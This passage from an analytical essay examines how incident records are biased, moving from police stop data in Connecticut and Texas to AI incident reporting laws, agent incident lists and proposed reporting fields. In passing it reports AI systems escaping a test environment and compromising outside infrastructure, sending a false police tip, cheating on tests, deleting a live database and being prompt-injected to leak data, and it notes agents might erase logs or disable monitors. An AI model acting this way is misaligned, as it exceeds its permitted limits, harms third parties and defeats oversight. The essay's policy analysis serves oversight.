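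A provider can follow up a random sample of cases to find some of these harms. A hospital could ask doctors and patients to check 1,000 randomly chosen notes against what they remember, or against a recording if they had agreed to one. Harms that are too rare to find in 100,000 transcripts will almost never appear in 1,000 notes, but transcription errors may be common enough to find this way. The hospital should also record who declines, because a patient with something embarrassing in the notes may be less willing to review them.

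## Who writes the record, and under what duty

Every method described so far assumes that the recorded cases happened and were labelled correctly. But police officers write their own stop records, and AI companies write most of the records of what their monitors catch. Both can distort the evidence that others use to judge them, on purpose or through carelessness. In Connecticut and Texas, people found inaccurate stop records by comparing them with information the officers didn't control.

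### Connecticut's unmatched tickets

Connecticut police have to report their traffic stops to a state project that looks for racial profiling. The project's auditors compared the state police's reports with the tickets in the courts' infractions database. Every ticket should appear in both, but at least 26,000 reports (3.2%) from 2014 to 2021 had no matching ticket, and at least 16,000 tickets (2.4%) from 2015 to 2021 had no matching report (Connecticut Governor's Office, 2023, *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records*).

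The auditors had identified 130 officers with unusually many discrepancies, and the governor appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. According to CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024), Daly concluded that 74 of the 81 still on active duty had probably not committed intentional misconduct. The other seven may have falsified data. News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets* reports that one trooper may have entered verbal warnings as tickets to look more productive. The ACLU of Connecticut's *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024) rejects the reassuring interpretation, maintaining that tens of thousands of records were false and that they overstated stops of white drivers and understated stops of drivers of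 colour.

Much of this dispute is about intent, which matters for discipline but hardly at all for statistics. An invented ticket adds a nonexistent driver to the data whether the trooper wanted to hide profiling or to look busy. Whether the stop took place matters much more to the statistics, and Daly's findings help the police on that question. Some unmatched reports concerned "town tickets", which never enter the infractions database, and a mistyped number can also prevent a match. The 26,000 is therefore a count of discrepancies, and nobody knows how many of those drivers existed.

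Error rates of 2 or 3% can still matter. Suppose troopers write 1,000 real tickets, 250 of them to minority drivers. In the worst case, they fail to report 24 of those 250 and invent 32 tickets for white drivers. The recorded minority share then falls from 25% to 22%, and the ratio of minority to white drivers falls by 13%. The national darkness test found a smaller difference, 3 or 4%, between daylight and night. Errors that are equally common in light and dark don't bias the darkness test, but they can bias a comparison with the population.

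Matching also works only where a stop leaves a second record. Courts keep no record of verbal warnings, so auditors can't use matching to find an invented warning.

### Hispanic drivers recorded as white

In November 2015 the Austin television station KXAN reported that Texas state troopers were recording many Hispanic drivers as white. Its reporters reviewed 16 million records, according to their account for IRE, an association of investigative journalists. KERA News (2015) reported that the most common surnames among drivers recorded as white included Garcia, Martinez and Hernandez.

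Surnames are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, so the best way to check one state's records is to compare them with another's. Pierson and colleagues found that police had recorded 79% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic in Arizona and 70% in Colorado, but only 37% in Texas. They corrected the Texas data by reclassifying drivers with these surnames as Hispanic if troopers had recorded them as white or left the field blank. This probably misclassified some white drivers as Hispanic.

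The department's spokesman blamed a limited set of codes in its databases. Troopers were relying on information from driver's licences at the time. The department's director told lawmakers that troopers could solve the problem by asking drivers their race (Texas Tribune, 2015).

*Not so black and white* (Luh, 2022) offers a less innocent explanation. A biased trooper who searches many minority drivers and finds nothing can hide the failed searches by recording those drivers as white. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this would affect an outcome test.

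| | Hispanic drivers: hits ÷ searches | White drivers: hits ÷ searches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |
| 20 Hispanic searches recorded as white, at random | 16 ÷ 80 = 20% | 34 ÷ 120 = 28% |
| 20 failed Hispanic searches recorded as white | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% |

Selective errors remove the gap, which random errors would shrink only slightly. Luh estimates that misreporting in Texas from 2010 to 2015 raised the recorded success rate of searches of Hispanic drivers by 17%. If troopers misrecorded only failed searches, they would have relabelled about one in seven searches of Hispanic drivers. A shortage of codes can't explain errors that depend on what a search found.

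In December 2015, just after KXAN's report, troopers began recording a much smaller share of drivers with Hispanic surnames as white. Gera and Pierson therefore excluded all earlier data from their comparison of how officers perceived the same driver. An analyst who didn't know about the change might mistake the sudden rise in recorded stops of Hispanic drivers for a crackdown.

Errors in recorded ethnicity are sometimes obvious without checking surnames. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, issued more than 73,000 traffic tickets between 2015 and September 2020 and recorded six of the recipients as Hispanic. According to ProPublica, the parish's population was 18% Hispanic in 2020.

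### What California made agencies collect

California's Racial and Identity Profiling Act of 2015 requires officers to record the time, place, reason and result of each stop, along with any search, its legal basis and what it found. The requirement covers stops of pedestrians as well as drivers, including stops that end without a ticket. Large agencies began collecting data in 2018 and the smallest in 2022. Because the data include stops without a search, Gaebler and Goel could calculate the search rates that their combined test needs.

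California law requires officers to record the race they perceive and forbids them to ask. Texas law gives priority to the race the driver states. Asking is better for measuring who bears the burden of police stops, but an officer who discriminates reacts to the race they perceive, so perception is the right measure for a test of bias. Officers can still make dishonest entries under either rule. California also bars agencies from sending names to the state, which protects drivers but prevents outsiders from repeating the surname check.

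Reviewers of an AI monitor's flags could distort a hit rate the way the Texas troopers did. Suppose a provider judges its Spanish-language team by hit rate, and 20 of the team's 100 flagged conversations are harmful. If the team labels 20 of the 80 false alarms "internal test" and excludes them, its hit rate rises from 20% to 25%. An auditor could catch this by checking the label against data the reviewers didn't enter, such as whether the account belonged to an employee.

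### Duties to report AI incidents

Laws now require some AI companies to write records that they used to write voluntarily or not at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The table shows the main EU and US rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
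|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Nothing by default |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | Nothing by default |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
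| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | Annual reports by the office |
| Federal steps of October 2026 | AI developers, to federal agencies | Control incidents, near misses, breaches | "Immediately", but no statute sets a deadline | No rule yet |

None of these rules requires a company to report its exposure. Article 72 of the EU Act comes closest. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, but the provider keeps the data unless an authority asks for them. California is still an exception, because it requires companies testing self-driving cars to report mileage as well as collisions.

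The EU definition of a serious incident, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the reporting duty for high-risk systems (Article 73) separately from the one for general-purpose models (Article 55). Reports about a general-purpose model go to Brussels, and reports about a high-risk product built on it go to a national authority, so neither body automatically receives them all. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, for most systems until December 2027 at the latest.

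California's definition is narrower. It mainly covers deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model or somebody steals it, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law similar to New York's, also with a 72-hour deadline, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its test environment.

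The federal government has started to act without a new law. In October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it began designing a process for this. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Incidents in which somebody tricks the agent with malicious instructions belong in a different category. The guidance also covers near misses and recommends that companies keep tamper-evident logs.

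US securities law imposes a wider duty to disclose, but it covers only risks that would matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked, for 1,901 incidents, whether the company's filings before and after the event disclosed that type of risk. In half of the cases, the company disclosed it neither before nor after. Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which can hurt the company directly, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media.

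### One event under different thresholds

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published that September, notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The same event can therefore be included in the EU's incident count but not in California's.

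OpenAI may not have had to notify the EU either. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the question unresolved, because the attack caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding. If OpenAI had read the definition more narrowly, the EU might have no report. Fischer and Presta add that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

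A high reporting threshold can hide events and also make a rising trend look like a falling one. Suppose agents break out of their limits 40 times in one year, with one breakout injuring somebody, and 80 times in the next, with no injuries. A count of injuries falls from 1 to 0 while breakouts double. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws, so California's first summary could list none for 2026. That zero wouldn't give an upper limit on the rate, because nobody has to report the number of runs.

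Deadlines affect the data too, because most run from the day a company discovers an incident. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. In such a case, a company could meet a 15-day deadline more than two months after the event.

Such delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 30 incidents happen every month, and companies discover a third of them in the same month, a third in the next month and a third in the month after. At the end of June, the record will contain 30 incidents for April, 20 for May and 10 for June. An analyst who has only the date of each incident would see a steep decline. If the record also includes discovery dates, the analyst can estimate how many recent incidents have yet to be discovered.

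### Lists of agent incidents

Voluntary disclosure affects counts even more than legal thresholds do. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, which evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions.

| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
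| Companies that asked for anonymity | 2 |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic's three cards describe many incidents in enough detail for METR to include them. A developer that published no similar document would add no incidents to those rows of the table.

METR's own tests don't provide a count either. METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, but listed only the most interesting cases. It also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

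That warning applies to one of METR's more reassuring findings. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is true of the listed cases, but an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to be listed, so the list can't show how often that happens.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates, and merged duplicates to get 487 records. They also separated events that harmed somebody from demonstrations that harm was possible, two categories that are easy to confuse. In 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database, and the company is a documented victim. Researchers showed the same year that a crafted email could make Microsoft's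 Copilot leak data, but that case has no documented victim.

| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that somebody reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but this depends almost entirely on the mix of sources. If security researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities, the percentage would fall to about 27% even if agents were no safer.

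The mix of sources can also create a false pattern. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 8% of those about simple assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records were vulnerabilities or demonstrations, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous agents were attacks or failures. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, using the whole catalogue, the shares ranged only from 34% to 45%, with assistants at 42%. Autonomy may still increase risk, but these records can't show that it does.

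Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts "track who publishes" and do not measure failure rates or rank vendors. The largest source is one independent research site, and companies with mature disclosure programmes appear more often. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest, but their warning about the counts works against any temptation to exaggerate the danger.

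### Why rankings penalise openness

A company's place in a ranking based on such lists depends on three factors:

published incidents = incidents × share the company detects × share it publishes

Suppose company X has 100 incidents, detects 80 and publishes 40. Company Y has 400, detects 100 and publishes 5. Y has four times as many incidents, but a comparison of published counts would make X look eight times worse.

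If customers, insurers or regulators use the ranking, X can improve its position most easily by publishing less. Withholding half of its reports would improve its score as much as preventing half of its incidents. Better monitoring would worsen its score, because if X detected all 100 incidents and still published half, its count would rise from 40 to 50.

Companies can still face consequences for incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those operators had to publish their records, whereas companies volunteered much of what METR lists. A ranking becomes defensible when every company has to report the same kinds of event, along with its exposure, and somebody checks how many events each company missed.

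### Proposals

Health and transport authorities have long run adverse-event systems, which collect reports of harm and, in some cases, near misses. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a version for AI that combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of events the law doesn't cover, and reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Such a system would reveal new kinds of failure. But NASA, which runs aviation's voluntary reporting system, states that its reports can't show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

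GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal company use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases and specifying which data developers must preserve. Including near misses would give analysts many more cases to study, but the first year's count would jump because the definition had changed. Regulators could avoid confusion by marking the reports that would have met the old threshold.

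Open models need a different arrangement, because their developers have no logs of how people use them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, propose extending reporting to the whole deployment supply chain, so that a hospital that runs an open model, or the firm that hosts it, would have to report. They also criticise laws that base the duty to report on how much computing power went into a model, since a small model with access to tools can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. Nobody will report reliably on a private user with bad intentions, so the only evidence of the harm such a user causes may come from victims.

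### Objections

The most straightforward objection is that a written investigation of every near miss would overwhelm a small company, and even a large one might learn little from the thousandth similar case. Assistant A's provider, which confirmed 1,200 harmful conversations, could report that total to the regulator, investigate all the severe cases, and closely study a random sample of the rest.

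Transcripts raise greater privacy concerns than counts. A conversation about suicide can identify someone even without a name. Most of the methods in earlier sections need only monthly totals, although a total for a rare language or a small customer may still identify particular people. Investigators need transcripts, but for far fewer cases, and could read them on the company's systems without taking copies.

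Companies' strongest reason to stay silent is probably legal exposure. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could help someone suing the company. But in the EU, according to Latham & Watkins, failing to report can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and companies may also face civil claims from users. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure companies only a little, since a claimant could still try to use the facts in the report.

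IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Limiting the protection to the contents of the report seems reasonable. If it also covered the harm itself, victims would have to bear their own losses so that the regulator could get better data.

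### The minimum fields

The methods in earlier sections would need two kinds of data. The first table lists what a company would record for each incident.

| Field for each incident | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| A permanent identifier | To merge duplicates and match records from other sources |
| Dates of the event, its discovery and the report | To correct for late discovery |
| Product, model version and the agent's permissions | To match incidents with the right measure of exposure |
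| How the company found out: monitor, user, outsider or random audit | To separate changes in harm from changes in detection |
| Real harm, near miss or test, with type and severity | To keep demonstrations out of harm rates |
| Monitor's score and the cut-off in force | To estimate the threshold |
| Groups under comparison, such as language or type of customer | To run the outcome test and the combined test |

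Public sources can't supply all of these details. In the Agent Incident Registry, the agent's tool access was unknown for all 487 records, and 390 had no information on whether a safeguard had worked. The company usually has both details in its logs.

The second table lists the totals that the company would report for each month, including months without an incident.

| Monthly total, by product and group | Why analysts need it |
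|---|---|
| Conversations, agent runs, hours and tool calls | To calculate harm rates |
| Interactions flagged, reviewed and confirmed harmful | To calculate flag rates and hit rates |
| Random audit: number drawn, number harmful, and the judge's error rates | To estimate total harm and the monitor's catch rate |
| Share of traffic that the company can't review | To show what the audit leaves out |
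| Dates of changes to monitors, definitions and review rules | To avoid mistaking a new rule for a new trend |

Someone outside the company also has to be able to check the figures. Connecticut's auditors could find unmatched tickets because the courts kept their own list. To check exposure, an auditor could compare the reported number of agent runs with billing records, which a company has good reason to keep accurate. Incidents can sometimes be checked against records kept by those affected. Anthropic reported that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website during testing, and the State Department can compare that number with its own files. When the harm is bad advice in a private conversation, there may be no outside record, and an auditor would have to draw a new random sample from the company's logs.
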